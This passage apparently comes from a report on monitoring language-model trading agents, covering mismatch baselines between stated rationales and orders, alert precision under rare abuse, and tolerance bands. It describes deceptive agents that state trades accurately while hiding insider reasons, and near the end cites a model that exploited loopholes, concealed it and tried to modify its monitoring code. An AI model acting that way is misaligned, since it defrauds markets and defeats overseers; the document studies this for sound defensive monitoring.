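3. Apply the explanations in a fixed order. Remove a decision only when the explanations applied so far account for its whole difference.
4. Record how many decisions each explanation removes.
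5. Have people label a random sample of the decisions that remain.

Under the condition in step 3, a cause that explains only part of a gap doesn't remove the decision from the count. In the first Alder Foods example, the position limit explained only 1,000 of the 1,500 missing shares, so the decision stays in the count until the fill records explain the other 500.

The following count uses illustrative numbers for 10,000 decisions to trade. The matching rule compares every order with the rationale.

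| Explanation applied | Decisions removed | Mismatches left | Share of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw count) | | 4,000 | 40.0% |
| Misread text or a wrong link | 250 | 3,750 | 37.5% |
| Slicing | 1,950 | 1,800 | 18.0% |
| Partial fills, rejections and lost orders | 600 | 1,200 | 12.0% |
| Risk limits | 500 | 700 | 7.0% |
| Hedges and netting | 200 | 500 | 5.0% |
| Price moves | 300 | 200 | 2.0% |

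If the rule had compared parent orders from the start, the 1,950 mismatches caused only by slicing would not have appeared. The raw rate would have been about half as high, but the residual rate would still have been 2.0%. Other changes to the rule do affect the residual rate. If 60 of the remaining 200 mismatches involve only price, a rule that ignores price will lower the residual rate to 1.4%, but it will also miss any abuse that shows up only in the price.

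#### Changing the order of the explanations

Fill records and limits together remove 1,100 decisions in this example. Suppose fill records alone explain 600 of them, limits alone explain 300, and the other 200 can be explained only by using both.

| Sequence | Credited to fills | Credited to limits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills first | 600 | 500 | 1,100 |
| Limits first | 800 | 300 | 1,100 |

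The 200 decisions with two causes are removed from the count at the later of the two steps that address those causes. Reordering the steps therefore changes how many mismatches are attributed to each step but not the total, as long as the monitor tests each explanation against the same records regardless of the order. The limits within the risk step must still be applied in their original order.

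The credited numbers are therefore a poor guide to which cause a firm should fix first. A more useful measure is how many mismatches would become unexplained again if the monitor lost one explanation and kept the rest. Here that number is 800 for the fill records and 500 for the limits, regardless of the order in which the monitor applies the explanations.

#### Checking the explained decisions

A false record can wrongly remove a decision from the count. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent trading on a simulated brokerage account. The broker once sent a success message with no order number, so the software logged "submitted" for trades that never existed and used up five one-time trading rules on them. The operator found the error by reading the journal.

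A monitor that relied on this log would have attributed the missing trades to unfilled orders. Reviewers should therefore also check a few decisions from each step and return any that the monitor explained wrongly. They should check some apparent matches too, because a misread rationale can seem to match the wrong order.

### Labelling what remains

Suppose reviewers label a random 100 of the 200 remaining decisions. They find 64 honest errors by the agent, 24 faults in the monitor or its records, 12 cases they cannot determine, and no suspected abuse. At that rate, faults in the monitor or its records account for about 48 of the 200, so fixing them would lower the residual rate to about 1.5%. Until then, the firm should report the rate as a range, from 1.8% without the undetermined cases to 2.0% with them.

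#### Disagreement between labellers

Two people should label each case independently, because annotators can agree on most cases and still arrive at very different mismatch rates. Liu and colleagues had two annotators judge whether each model's successive trades in a share followed coherently from one another. The annotators agreed on 94.4% of 1,293 pairs of trades, but one marked 15 pairs (1.2%) as only partly coherent and the other marked 77 (6.0%).

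Agreement was high mainly because both annotators called most pairs coherent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.944 - 0.891}{1 - 0.891} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When one label is rare, kappa can be low even if labellers agree on most cases. Gwet's AC1, an agreement measure less sensitive to this, was 0.94 for the same labels. A firm should therefore publish each labeller's count of mismatches as well as any agreement score.

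The annotators and two outside practitioners reviewed the 72 disputed pairs together and marked 60 of them as partly coherent. The final count was 70, close to the stricter annotator's. If the firm had relied on the more lenient annotator alone, it would have found only about a fifth of the cases.

Language models can label more cases than people, but they also struggle with rare categories. GPT-6 Pro agreed with the final labels on 93% of these pairs, but its F1 score on the flagged pairs alone was only 0.44. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms on a scale from zero to one.

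Hindsight can bias labels too. Liu and colleagues had annotators list the important facts about a share without seeing any later prices, and before they saw the model's report or the direction of its trade. Reviewers of mismatches also should not see whether the trade made money.

#### Abuse that reviewers miss

Even if reviewers find no abuse in 100 of the 200 cases, some of the 200 may still be abusive. If four were, a random sample of 100 would miss all four about 6% of the time. Reviewers can also mistake concealment for an honest error.

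Abuse that the firm counts as benign can inflate the baseline. If $a$ is the share of all decisions that are abusive, $s$ the share of those that leave a residual mismatch, and $b$ the true baseline, the measured rate is

$$m = (1-a)b + as, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{m - as}{1-a}$$

Suppose the measured rate is 2.0% and 60% of abusive decisions leave a mismatch ($s = 0.6$). The true baseline is 1.94% if one decision in 1,000 is abusive ($a = 0.001$) and 1.41% if one in 100 is ($a = 0.01$). The firm does not know $a$ or $s$, so it should try several plausible values of each.

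Rare abuse barely changes the mismatch rate, but it can still do harm if the firm also uses the decisions it measured to define which mismatches are normal, because the monitor would then fail to flag similar abuse. If a later investigation finds abuse from the measurement period, the firm should remove the affected decisions and recalculate.

### How precise the rate is

The usual margin of error works badly for small proportions. If an agent has three mismatches in 150 decisions, the standard formula gives a 95% interval from −0.2% to 4.2%, although a rate cannot be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this:

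$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of decisions, and $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For this agent, the interval runs from 0.7% to 5.7%.

The formula also works when there are no mismatches. GPT-6 Sol had none at 96 trading points in the simulated Chinese accounts, which is compatible with a true mismatch rate as high as 3.8%. Qwen3 235B's rate of 25.0% comes from only 40 trading points, and its interval runs from 14% to 40%.

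#### Decisions on the same day

For 200 mismatches in 10,000 decisions, the Wilson interval runs from 1.7% to 2.3%. But the formula assumes independent decisions, and decisions by agents trading in the same market on the same day are not independent. On DX Terminal Pro, 1,544 of 3,454 active agents bought one token within a single hour. If the price had moved too quickly for any of their orders to fill, a monitor would have recorded 1,544 mismatches from one event.

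Suppose the 10,000 decisions cover 20 days with 500 decisions each. Nineteen of the days have five mismatches each, and the other day has 105. The average is still 2.0%, but the rate on a normal day is 1.0%.

To allow for this, the firm can treat each day as a single observation. It draws 20 days at random from its 20, allowing repeats, calculates the mismatch rate, and repeats the process thousands of times. Some draws leave out the bad day, and others include it two or three times. The middle 95% of the results range from 1.0% to 4.0%, more than five times the width of the original interval.

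On DXAP, ignoring this clustering made intervals about 2.5 times too narrow. Precision improves with the square root of the sample size, so 10,000 decisions with that much clustering give about as much precision as 1,600 independent ones ($10{,}000 / 2.5^2$). The DXAP figure comes from trading results rather than mismatches, so a firm has to estimate its own figure for mismatches. Whatever that figure is, adding days will improve precision more than adding agents on the same days.

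#### Identical control agents

Barton and colleagues also ran copies with byte-identical prompt templates to measure how much results vary when nothing has changed. The copies' profits and losses differed by about \$3,500, and the laboratory now treats any smaller difference as noise.

The same method works for mismatches. Suppose several identical copies of an agent have residual rates between 1.6% and 2.4%. If the firm changes the prompt and the rate rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, the new prompt may have had no effect.

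Copies of an agent that run on the same days show the noise from the model and from small timing differences, but not the difference between a calm month and a turbulent one. A firm testing a new prompt should therefore run the old and new versions at the same time. Barton and colleagues retracted two claims about profitable groups of agents after checking which days each group had traded.

### Why one average misleads

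The residual rate tends to rise with latency, in thin markets and when limits bind. More decisions then need an explanation, often more than one, and any missing record leaves a mismatch behind. The 200 mismatches in the illustrative count might divide as follows:

| Market | Decisions | Residual mismatches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid shares, calm | 8,000 | 56 | 0.7% |
| Liquid shares, volatile | 1,500 | 54 | 3.6% |
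| Thinly traded shares | 500 | 90 | 18.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

The 2.0% average does not represent any of these groups. If the firm moves 1,500 decisions from calm, liquid shares to thinly traded ones, the overall rate rises to about 4.6% even though no group's rate changes. A monitor that tracks only the average will wrongly flag the agents as less reliable.

Differences between agents can be just as large. In *ReguSim*, GPT-6 Astra had 14.6% of its orders rejected when its instructions described an aggressive trader, but 3.2% when they described a conservative one. For Kimi K3, the figures were 28.8% and 9.0%. Rejections are one cause of mismatches, so a baseline measured on a cautious agent will probably be too low for an aggressive one using the same model.

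A firm should therefore measure the rate by agent, strategy and market state, as far as its data allow. Measuring a 2% rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 independent decisions, or nearly 19,000 if the decisions are as strongly clustered as DXAP's. Few agents trade that often, so the firm can combine agents that share a model, a prompt and limits, and accept a wider margin of error for any group that is still small.

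#### When to measure again

A baseline mismatch rate applies only to the system it was measured on, because a new limit, model or prompt can change it. On DX Terminal Pro, Barton and colleagues went through 24 versions of the prompt in about three weeks before launch, then kept the model, prompt template and checks fixed for the 21 days of live trading. A baseline measured during testing would not have described the live system.

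The same team replayed 3,000 stored scenarios to compare prompts before deploying them. A replay can show whether the agent misstates quantities or departs from its own plan more often under a new prompt. It cannot show how the agent's orders will fill, so the firm still needs to count mismatches again after launch.

Some changes happen without the firm deciding on them. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host, so the version in use may not be the one the firm tested. When Tian and colleagues requested a single DeepSeek or Claude model, they received several different model identifiers. The monitor should store the identifier returned with each response and start a new baseline when it changes.

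An agent can also rewrite its own instructions. In Zhang's system, the agent reviewed its trading every night and could revise its strategies. Over five weeks, the software automatically applied 56 revisions to 20 strategies. All of them changed the written case for a position, and 49 also edited existing trading rules. An earlier revision, which the operator approved, corrected position caps written as percentages in a strategy that used decimals. The caps had never restricted anything, so the correction could stop the agent's purchases at a level they had previously passed. The monitor needs each strategy's version number to trace a shift like this to its cause.

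Between known changes, the firm can watch the rate for unexpected shifts, but frequent checks produce false alarms. Barton and colleagues describe a p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect) that moved from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data accumulated. Anyone who stopped at the first value would have reported strong evidence of an effect. The firm should decide in advance when to check and how large a shift matters, using the differences between identical copies of the agent and between ordinary days as a guide.

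## How the baseline limits what a monitor can catch

At a residual mismatch rate of 2%, the monitor wrongly flags 2 of every 100 honest decisions. Because honest decisions vastly outnumber abusive ones, even a low rate can produce far more false alerts than true ones, and reviewers have time to check only some of the alerts.

### Precision when abuse is rare

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of abusive decisions that it flags. Its precision is the share of its alerts that are real abuse. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, connects the two. If $a$ is the share of decisions that are abusive, $s$ the sensitivity and $b$ the residual baseline, then

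$$\text{precision} = \frac{as}{as + (1-a)b}$$

The numerator is the share of all decisions that are both abusive and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are honest but also flagged.

Suppose a firm's agents make 100,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are abusive, and the monitor flags nine of the 10. At a residual baseline of 5%, it also flags about 5,000 of the 99,990 honest decisions. About one alert in 560 is real abuse, a precision of 0.18%. Flagging all 10 would raise the precision only to 0.20%, while halving the baseline would almost double it.

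*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The fallacy is to judge an alarm by the test's accuracy and ignore how rare the event is. Axelsson imagined a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both intrusions would need a false-alarm rate of 0.001% for 66% of its alarms to be real. At 0.1%, it would raise 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Missing 30% of the intrusions has a much smaller effect, lowering the share of real alarms from 66% to 58% at the 0.001% false-alarm rate.

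Axelsson also expected staff to stop trusting such a system. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants suggested that most lose faith in an alarm once half its warnings are false. Nobody had run such experiments in computer security, so this part of the argument is less certain than the arithmetic.

### Fifty reviews a day

Suppose the firm can review 50 alerts a day, and reviewers pick them at random. At a 5% baseline, they see about 1% of the alerts and come across an abusive decision roughly once every 11 days. End-to-end sensitivity, the share of abusive decisions that the monitor flags and a reviewer examines, is about 0.9%.

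| Residual baseline | False alarms a day | Precision | End-to-end sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 0.18% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 2,000 | 0.45% | 2.2% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.89% | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.3% | 41% |
| 0.04% | 40 | 18% | 90% |

As long as there are more alerts than reviews, the number of abusive decisions reviewers see equals the number of reviews multiplied by the precision. Doubling the staff at a 5% baseline therefore raises end-to-end sensitivity only to 1.8%, and reaching 90% would take about 100 times the staff. Once the baseline falls to about 0.04%, 50 reviews cover every alert, and the monitor's own sensitivity limits how many abusive decisions reviewers see.

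According to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to \$1 Million FINRA Fine*, the system at the US broker Velocity Clearing raised nearly 150,000 alerts for possible manipulation, and staff closed 98% of them without investigating them. Staff closed about a third on the day they appeared. FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm for Trade Surveillance Failures* adds that the firm at times relied on a single employee and gave reviewers no written guidance.

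Velocity replaced the system in July 2023. The new one has since raised about 15.2 million alerts, and more than 5.2 million were still unreviewed in early 2025, according to FX News Group's *Velocity Clearing to pay \$1M fine for alleged non-compliance*. One person reviewing 50 alerts a day, 250 days a year, would need about 1,200 years to review all 15.2 million. Hardly anyone investigated the alerts, so they provide no estimate of the system's precision either.

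### Reviewing the most suspicious alerts first

Reviewers can do much better than a random draw if something distinguishes abusive alerts from honest ones. The monitor could, for example, score each alert by the size of the unexplained difference and by how soon important news followed the trade. Suppose honest and abusive scores are both normally distributed with the same spread, and the average abusive score is two standard deviations higher. Reviewers then examine the 50 alerts with the highest scores.

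| Residual baseline | End-to-end, random reviews | End-to-end, highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% | 33% |
| 2% | 2.2% | 45% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 41% | 87% |

Ranking helps most when the baseline is high, because reviewers then have to skip the most alerts. It does not fully make up for a high baseline, since ranking at 5% still catches less than random reviews at 0.1%. The benefit also depends heavily on how good the score is. If the two averages are only one standard deviation apart, ranking at a 5% baseline catches 8% of the abuse instead of 33%.

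### Raising the threshold

Both tables assume that the monitor still flags 90% of the abuse as the baseline falls. This is reasonable if the firm lowers the baseline by explaining more honest mismatches, for instance by connecting the monitor to fill records, and if those explanations do not also clear abusive trades. It is not reasonable if the firm only sets the monitor to ignore smaller differences.

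Suppose the monitor gives every decision a single score and flags those above a threshold. The average score for abusive decisions is again two standard deviations above the average for honest ones. Raising the threshold now reduces alerts on both abusive and honest decisions.

| False-alarm rate | Sensitivity | Alerts a day | End-to-end, 50 random reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 5,006 | 0.6% |
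| 1% | 37% | 1,004 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 101 | 6.8% |
| 0.049% | 10% | 50 | 10% |

Raising the threshold still improves the end result because reviewers waste less time. But at the highest threshold in the table, nine of the 10 abusive decisions raise no alert, and hiring more reviewers would not uncover them. A firm that reaches a false-alarm rate of 0.1% by raising the threshold catches 6.8% of the abuse, compared with 41% if it reaches that rate by explaining honest mismatches.

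A narrow rule can miss even blatant abuse. FindKnowDo's *Broker Settles FINRA Charges for Trade Surveillance Failures* describes a broker whose alert required a cancellation within seconds of a genuine order, but orders in thinly traded options can stay open for minutes. The broker missed a customer's spoofing on at least 21 days in two months, and the customer made more than \$1 million.

### A scored check on DXAP's orders

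Barton and colleagues tested a scored check on orders that DXAP's agents had already written. The check predicted whether the exchange would liquidate the position. Liquidation is not abuse, but it is similarly uncommon and easy to verify.

A small language model read the same text as the trading agent, followed by the agent's order, and software used the model's internal activity to score the risk of liquidation. Flagging the riskiest 10% of positions caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, with a precision of 11.1%. A simpler check based on 25 measured features caught 57, with a precision of 8.9%. Flagging positions at random would have had a precision of 3.2%, the overall liquidation rate. The language model added nothing until it had read the order, so the method can screen finished orders but can't warn of a bad decision in advance. The laboratory marks the result as provisional.

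The simpler check's results can also test the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The check ranked a liquidated position above one that was not liquidated 82% of the time. If both groups' scores were normally distributed, their averages would be about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and nearly half the liquidations would be in the riskiest 10%. The actual share was 28%. The normal model can therefore overestimate how many liquidations receive the highest scores, which are the ones reviewers read.

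The same check would be much less precise if it had to find something far rarer. It caught 35% of the liquidations and wrongly flagged 9.2% of the other positions. At those rates, if one decision in 10,000 were abusive, about one alert in 2,650 would be real.

### How common abuse is

The rate of one abusive decision in 10,000 was arbitrary, and precision depends on it as much as on the baseline. The next table shows precision for a monitor that flags 90% of abuse.

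| Share of decisions that are abusive | 5% baseline | 2% baseline | 0.1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 31% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 4.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.45% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.9% |

The real share is hard to estimate because most abuse probably goes undetected. In *Stock Price Manipulation*, Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014) studied one type, in which someone trades aggressively at the end of the day to move the closing price. Funds and many financial contracts use that price, so a small distortion can be profitable. They estimate from cases prosecuted on four US and Canadian exchanges that about 1% of closing prices are manipulated, and that for each instance prosecuted, another 308 to 326 go undetected or unprosecuted.

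Their method models manipulation and detection together. They illustrate the idea with 100 people in two equal groups, each containing 10 manipulators. Regulators catch nine in the first group and one in the second, so counting prosecutions gives a manipulation rate of 10%, when the true rate is 20%. In the example, all the manipulators have an unusually high tolerance for risk, and regulators caught nine of the 10 people with that trait in the first group. Applying the same proportion to the 10 such people in the second group gives nine manipulators there, and an overall estimate of 18%. The full model repeats this inference in both directions. It requires at least one factor that affects manipulation but not detection, or the reverse.

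One closing price can follow thousands of trades, so 1% of closing prices does not mean 1% of trading decisions. Canadian figures show how much the unit matters. The law firm BLG (2026) reports that CIRO, the self-regulatory body for Canada's investment industry, referred 32 manipulation cases and nine insider-trading cases to the securities regulators in its 2026 fiscal year. CIRO's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2025) counts about 544 million equity trades in the previous year. Together, these figures give about one referred case for every 13 million trades. If each case involved 1,000 trades, one trade in 13,000 would be part of a suspected abuse. If undetected cases were also 300 times as common as detected ones, the share would be roughly one in 40.

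The UK's FCA publishes indicators of possible insider dealing, but they don't establish how much of it occurs. FCA's *OE-M08* puts the "market cleanliness" statistic, which is based on unusual price moves before takeover announcements, at 41.1% for 2025. The figure for 2022 was 25%, but the FCA has since adopted a method that produces higher values. Its two other indicators for 2025, based on trading activity instead of prices, were 8.1% and 5.5%. FCA's *Delivering assertive action on market abuse* warns that the cleanliness statistic has several limitations, including a shrinking sample.

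None of these figures describes language-model agents, so a firm should not treat any of them as the base rate. It can calculate precision for a range of plausible base rates and plan reviews that are worthwhile across most of that range.

The base rate also varies between markets. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found manipulation most likely in shares with mid to low liquidity and where some investors know much more than others, and concentrated at the ends of months and quarters. Honest mismatches are also more common in thinly traded shares, which limits how much a monitor gains from this pattern. In the earlier illustrative count, the rate of honest mismatches was 18% in thinly traded shares and 0.7% in calm, liquid ones. At those rates, abuse would have to be about 26 times as common in the thinly traded shares to give the same precision.

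### Alerts and referrals in existing surveillance

Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, used to publish how many alerts its surveillance system raised and what happened to them. The table gives figures for five half-years from ASIC (2012), ASIC (2013), its seventh and eighth supervision reports (both 2014), and its *Market integrity report 1 January to 31 June 2015*.

| Half-year | Alerts | Inquiries | Referred for investigation | Alerts per referral |
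|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2012 | 22,225 | 114 | 36 | 617 |
| First half of 2013 | 20,938 | 94 | 35 | 598 |
| Second half of 2013 | 19,255 | 102 | 31 | 621 |
| First half of 2014 | 17,091 | 122 | 21 | 814 |
| First half of 2015 | 18,388 | 102 | 37 | 497 |
| Total | 97,897 | 534 | 160 | 612 |

About one alert in 180 led to an inquiry and one in 610 to a referral, assuming every inquiry and referral began with an alert. Some may have begun with a complaint, and one inquiry can cover many alerts, so the 0.16% referral rate is not the system's precision. A referral also isn't proof of abuse, and some alerts that went no further may have flagged real abuse. The figures are more than a decade old and come from market surveillance, where there were no rationales to compare with orders. Still, they show that a public regulator has worked with hundreds of alerts for each case it pursued.

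Good alerts can give a false impression of good coverage, because precision is calculated only from the alerts a system raises and doesn't measure how much abuse it misses. The FCA's *Market Watch 79* describes a firm whose surveillance model had been faulty for several years. The model raised a reasonable number of good-quality alerts, some of which led to reports to the regulator, so the firm believed it was working. Compliance staff discovered the fault only when the trading side reported a concern and they found that the model had raised no alert about it.

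Finding missed cases requires checking trades that the monitoring tool did not flag. France's financial markets regulator, the AMF, did this at five asset managers for the period January 2018 to October 2021. Its *Publication of the SPOT inspection campaign summary on market abuse prevention systems* reports that inspectors tested a sample of trades that looked suspicious under the firms' own risk indicators. At two of the five firms, the tool had missed a significant share of these trades without a good reason. Four of the five never rechecked closed alerts, so they could not learn whether their reviewers were dismissing real abuse.

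### Detecting a change over many decisions

A single mismatch is weak evidence, but a rise in one agent's mismatch rate may be stronger. The number of decisions needed to detect a rise of $\delta$ is roughly

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, b(1-b)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided test that wrongly flags an unchanged agent 5% of the time, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. To detect a rise of one percentage point, the monitor needs about 9,900 decisions at a 20% baseline and about 1,200 at 2%. The formula omits the extra variation at the new, higher rate, and including it raises these figures to about 10,000 and 1,400.

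If clustering by day makes the usual intervals 2.5 times too narrow, as it did on DXAP, the monitor needs about six times as many decisions, or 62,000 and 7,600. An agent that makes 100 decisions a day would take about 20 months to reach 62,000 and 76 days to reach 7,600.

Abuse continues while the evidence accumulates. If the monitor flags 90% of abusive decisions and the baseline is 2%, a one-point rise in the flag rate means that about one decision in 90 is abusive. Over 1,200 decisions, that is about 14 abusive decisions. At a 20% baseline, the agent would make about 140 abusive decisions before the test was likely to detect the same rise, even if all its decisions were independent.

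This approach works best when a few agents commit most of the abuse. Suppose 1,000 agents each make 100 decisions a day, the baseline mismatch rate is 2%, and 10 of the day's 100,000 decisions are abusive. If one agent makes all 10, its mismatches rise from about two a day to 11, which is obvious almost at once. If the 10 are spread across the fleet, the overall mismatch rate rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. Detecting that would take about 16 million decisions, or five months of the fleet's trading. In that time, ordinary changes in markets and prompts would move the baseline by far more.

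Testing every agent brings back the base-rate problem. Among 1,000 honest agents, a test with a 5% false-positive rate will flag about 50, enough to fill a day's review capacity. A test with a 0.1% rate would flag about one, but it would need about two and a half times as many decisions to have the same chance of catching a real rise in the mismatch rate.

Intrusion detection has the same dilemma, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the system useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. Waiting is reasonable for a trading monitor when the likely harm is small, but it is a poor policy for a large trade just before a merger announcement, since an insider may need to trade only once.

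### Abuse that agrees with its stated reason

Suppose an agent reads a confidential email about a takeover bid for Alder Foods. It writes that strong earnings justify buying 5,000 shares, doesn't mention the bid, and buys exactly 5,000. The earnings really were strong. Every field the monitor can check matches, so a better matching rule or a larger review budget would make no difference. The Apollo simulation produced this type of abuse.

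Such cases limit sensitivity even if the monitor explains every honest mismatch. If $u$ is the share of abusive decisions whose orders agree with their rationales, and $s_m$ the share of the others that the monitor flags, then

$$s = (1-u)\,s_m + ub$$

The last term accounts for abusive orders that fill late or partially, as honest ones can. The monitor will flag some abusive trades by accident for this reason, at the same rate as it flags honest trades. A reviewer who finds the harmless cause of the mismatch will probably close the alert, so these accidental flags are of little use.

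Nobody has measured $u$ for trading agents, but reports from UK firms suggest it could be high. The FCA received 4,527 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2024, according to ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*. More than 87% involved suspected insider dealing, according to A-Team Insight. These are suspicions, not proven cases, and the mix partly reflects what firms look for. But if 87% of agents' abuse were insider dealing in which the orders matched the rationale, and the monitor flagged 90% of the rest, it would catch about 12% of all abuse, plus a few cases flagged by chance. Lowering the baseline from 5% to 0.1% would save reviewers much work but would not raise that 12%.

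An agent's orders can match its rationale and still be manipulative. An agent might write that it will post large sell orders to push the price down and then cancel them, and do exactly that. A monitor that only compares the text with the orders will record a match, even though the text plainly describes manipulation. The firm therefore needs to check separately what each rationale proposes and what information the agent had when it wrote it.

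A deceptive agent can easily make its rationale match its orders by stating the trade accurately and lying only about the reason. A firm has to use planted cases to establish that its monitor has a sensitivity of 90%, and if testers plant only abuse with mismatched orders, the figure will apply only to that kind of abuse. They should also plant insider trades with accurate quantities and plausible reasons, and report those results separately.

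## Setting tolerance bands and handling alerts

After measuring its mismatches, a firm has to decide which differences to ignore, which alerts to review and what evidence is enough to close a case. Many surveillance teams already struggle with this. *Banks boost AI surveillance but operational gaps stay* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a bank survey commissioned by Shield, a vendor of risk-management tools. More than 90% of the institutions still had alert-heavy systems. False positives were a highly significant problem for 52% of firms, compared with 7% for regulatory pressure.

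### A band for each cause

A tolerance band is useful only where results can vary without a fault. If a monitor can calculate from the records exactly what should have happened, a tolerance band only hides faults.

| Cause | Band on the remaining difference |
|---|---|
| Slicing, risk limits and netting | None, apart from documented rounding |
| Partial fills | None, because every missing share needs a recorded reason |
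| Converting a target weight into shares | The effect of the price change between the two readings, plus rounding |
| Hedge size | The usual gap between two pricing models |
| Price | The spread, expected impact and normal price movement over the delay |
| Timing | The measured clock error |

Where results vary, the firm can sort the honest differences in its labelled baseline by size and set the band at a chosen percentile. It should exclude decisions that reviewers labelled as agent errors. Those errors are benign, but a band wide enough to accept them would stop the firm from finding and fixing them.

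Each market state needs its own band, but some states will have little data. The earlier illustrative count had 8,000 decisions in calm, liquid shares and 500 in thinly traded ones. With a band at the 99.5th percentile, 40 of the decisions in calm shares would fall outside it, but only two or three of those in thinly traded shares would, which is too few to place the band reliably. The firm could combine data from similar shares or use a lower percentile until it has more data.

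The monitor should determine the market state from prices recorded before the agent's first order. Otherwise, an agent that pushes the price up will make the market look volatile and so widen its own tolerance band.

False alarms also add up across checks. If a monitor applies five independent checks and each wrongly flags 1% of honest decisions, together they flag 4.9%.

US inspectors look at these choices. FINRA's *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) criticises firms whose thresholds were too low or too high to identify meaningful activity, or did not suit the type of security. It also faults firms for not re-evaluating their thresholds when their business, customers or markets changed.

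### Choosing between a narrow and a wide band

Suppose a firm's agents make 10,000 decisions a day, one of which is abusive. Reviewers can examine 50 alerts, which they pick at random. The firm is choosing between two price bands.

| | Narrow band (0.5%) | Wide band (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest decisions flagged | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Abusive decisions flagged | 70% | 40% |
| Alerts a day | 201 | 40 |
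| Abuse caught with 50 reviews a day | 17% | 40% |
| Abuse caught if reviewers examine every alert | 70% | 40% |

With 50 reviews a day, the wide band catches more than twice as much abuse as the narrow band, even though it makes the monitor less sensitive. The narrow band becomes the better choice at about 115 reviews a day.

The narrow band is worth the extra reviewers if a missed case costs the firm more than about \$21,400 in fines, compensation and lost business. Each day, the narrow band raises about 160 more alerts and flags 0.3 more abusive decisions, so reviewers examine about 534 extra alerts, at \$40 each, to find one more case. If abuse were ten times rarer, the break-even cost would rise to about \$213,000.

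By the same reasoning, a single alert is worth reviewing if the probability of abuse multiplied by the cost of missing it exceeds the cost of the review. If a review costs \$40 and a miss costs \$100,000, an alert is worth reviewing when it has more than a 1-in-2,500 chance of being real. If the budget can't cover every alert above that threshold, reviewers should start with those that have the highest expected cost. Because missed abuse can cost more on a large trade, a large trade can deserve a narrower band than a small one.

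### What an excusing rule costs

Every rule that excuses a mismatch removes false alarms, but it may also excuse abuse that looks the same. For example, a rule might excuse any cancellation that follows a price move. Legitimate algorithms often cancel orders because the price has moved, but a spoofer also cancels decoy orders after they have moved the price.

Suppose the firm keeps the narrow band and adds a rule that removes 120 of the 200 daily false alarms but also removes the alerts for a tenth of the abusive decisions the monitor had flagged.

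| Reviews a day | Abuse caught without the rule | Abuse caught with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17% | 39% |
| Enough for every alert | 70% | 63% |

The rule helps the firm that can review only 50 alerts but hurts the firm that can review them all. When a firm has more alerts than it can review, a rule helps if it removes a smaller share of the real cases than of all alerts. Once reviewers can read every alert, a rule only saves them work, and they miss any abuse it filters out without catching more elsewhere.

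A firm misses more abuse as it adds rules that excuse mismatches. If ten rules each independently excuse 3% of the abuse that reaches them, together they excuse 26%. A firm should therefore test the whole set whenever it adds a rule.

### Deleting a mismatch or lowering its score

When a monitor finds a benign explanation for a mismatch, such as a partial fill, it can delete the mismatch or keep it with a lower score. Deleting it treats the odds of abuse as zero, even if the explanation only lowers them. Suppose there are five abusive mismatches for every 1,000 honest ones, odds of 1 to 200, and a partial fill accompanies 60% of the honest mismatches and 20% of the abusive ones. The odds of abuse for a mismatch with a partial fill should then be a third as high, or 1 to 600.

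A mismatch that looks benign can matter once other evidence arrives. If a takeover announcement follows the trade, and such announcements are 30 times as common after abusive trades as after honest ones, the odds of abuse rise to 1 to 20. A monitor would then move the mismatch near the top of the queue, which it can do only if it has kept the record. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the two clues are independent among honest trades and among abusive ones. That is only roughly true, because leaked news can also cause partial fills by moving the price.

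Deletion is easy to explain to an inspector. It also doesn't require firms to estimate how often abusive trades have each explanation, which most have too few confirmed cases to do well.

A sensible compromise is to delete a difference only when system records account for it exactly, as when replaying a position limit reproduces the executed order, and otherwise to lower its score. Even with an exact explanation, the monitor should excuse only the difference, not the whole decision. A position limit can explain why an agent bought 4,000 shares instead of 5,000, but not why it bought any the day before a takeover bid.

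### Testing the excuses

Evidence for an agent's excuse should come from systems that the agent cannot write to. If an agent writes that the rest of its order did not fill, the monitor should check the broker's record. The same caution applies to summaries by the monitor's own language model. The AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, says in *AI in Capital Markets* (2026) that firms should not treat a language model's output as evidence unless they can trace it to source data and a person has reviewed it. The AFM also cites an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to exploit loopholes in its programming tasks, concealed what it was doing and tried to modify the code that monitored it.

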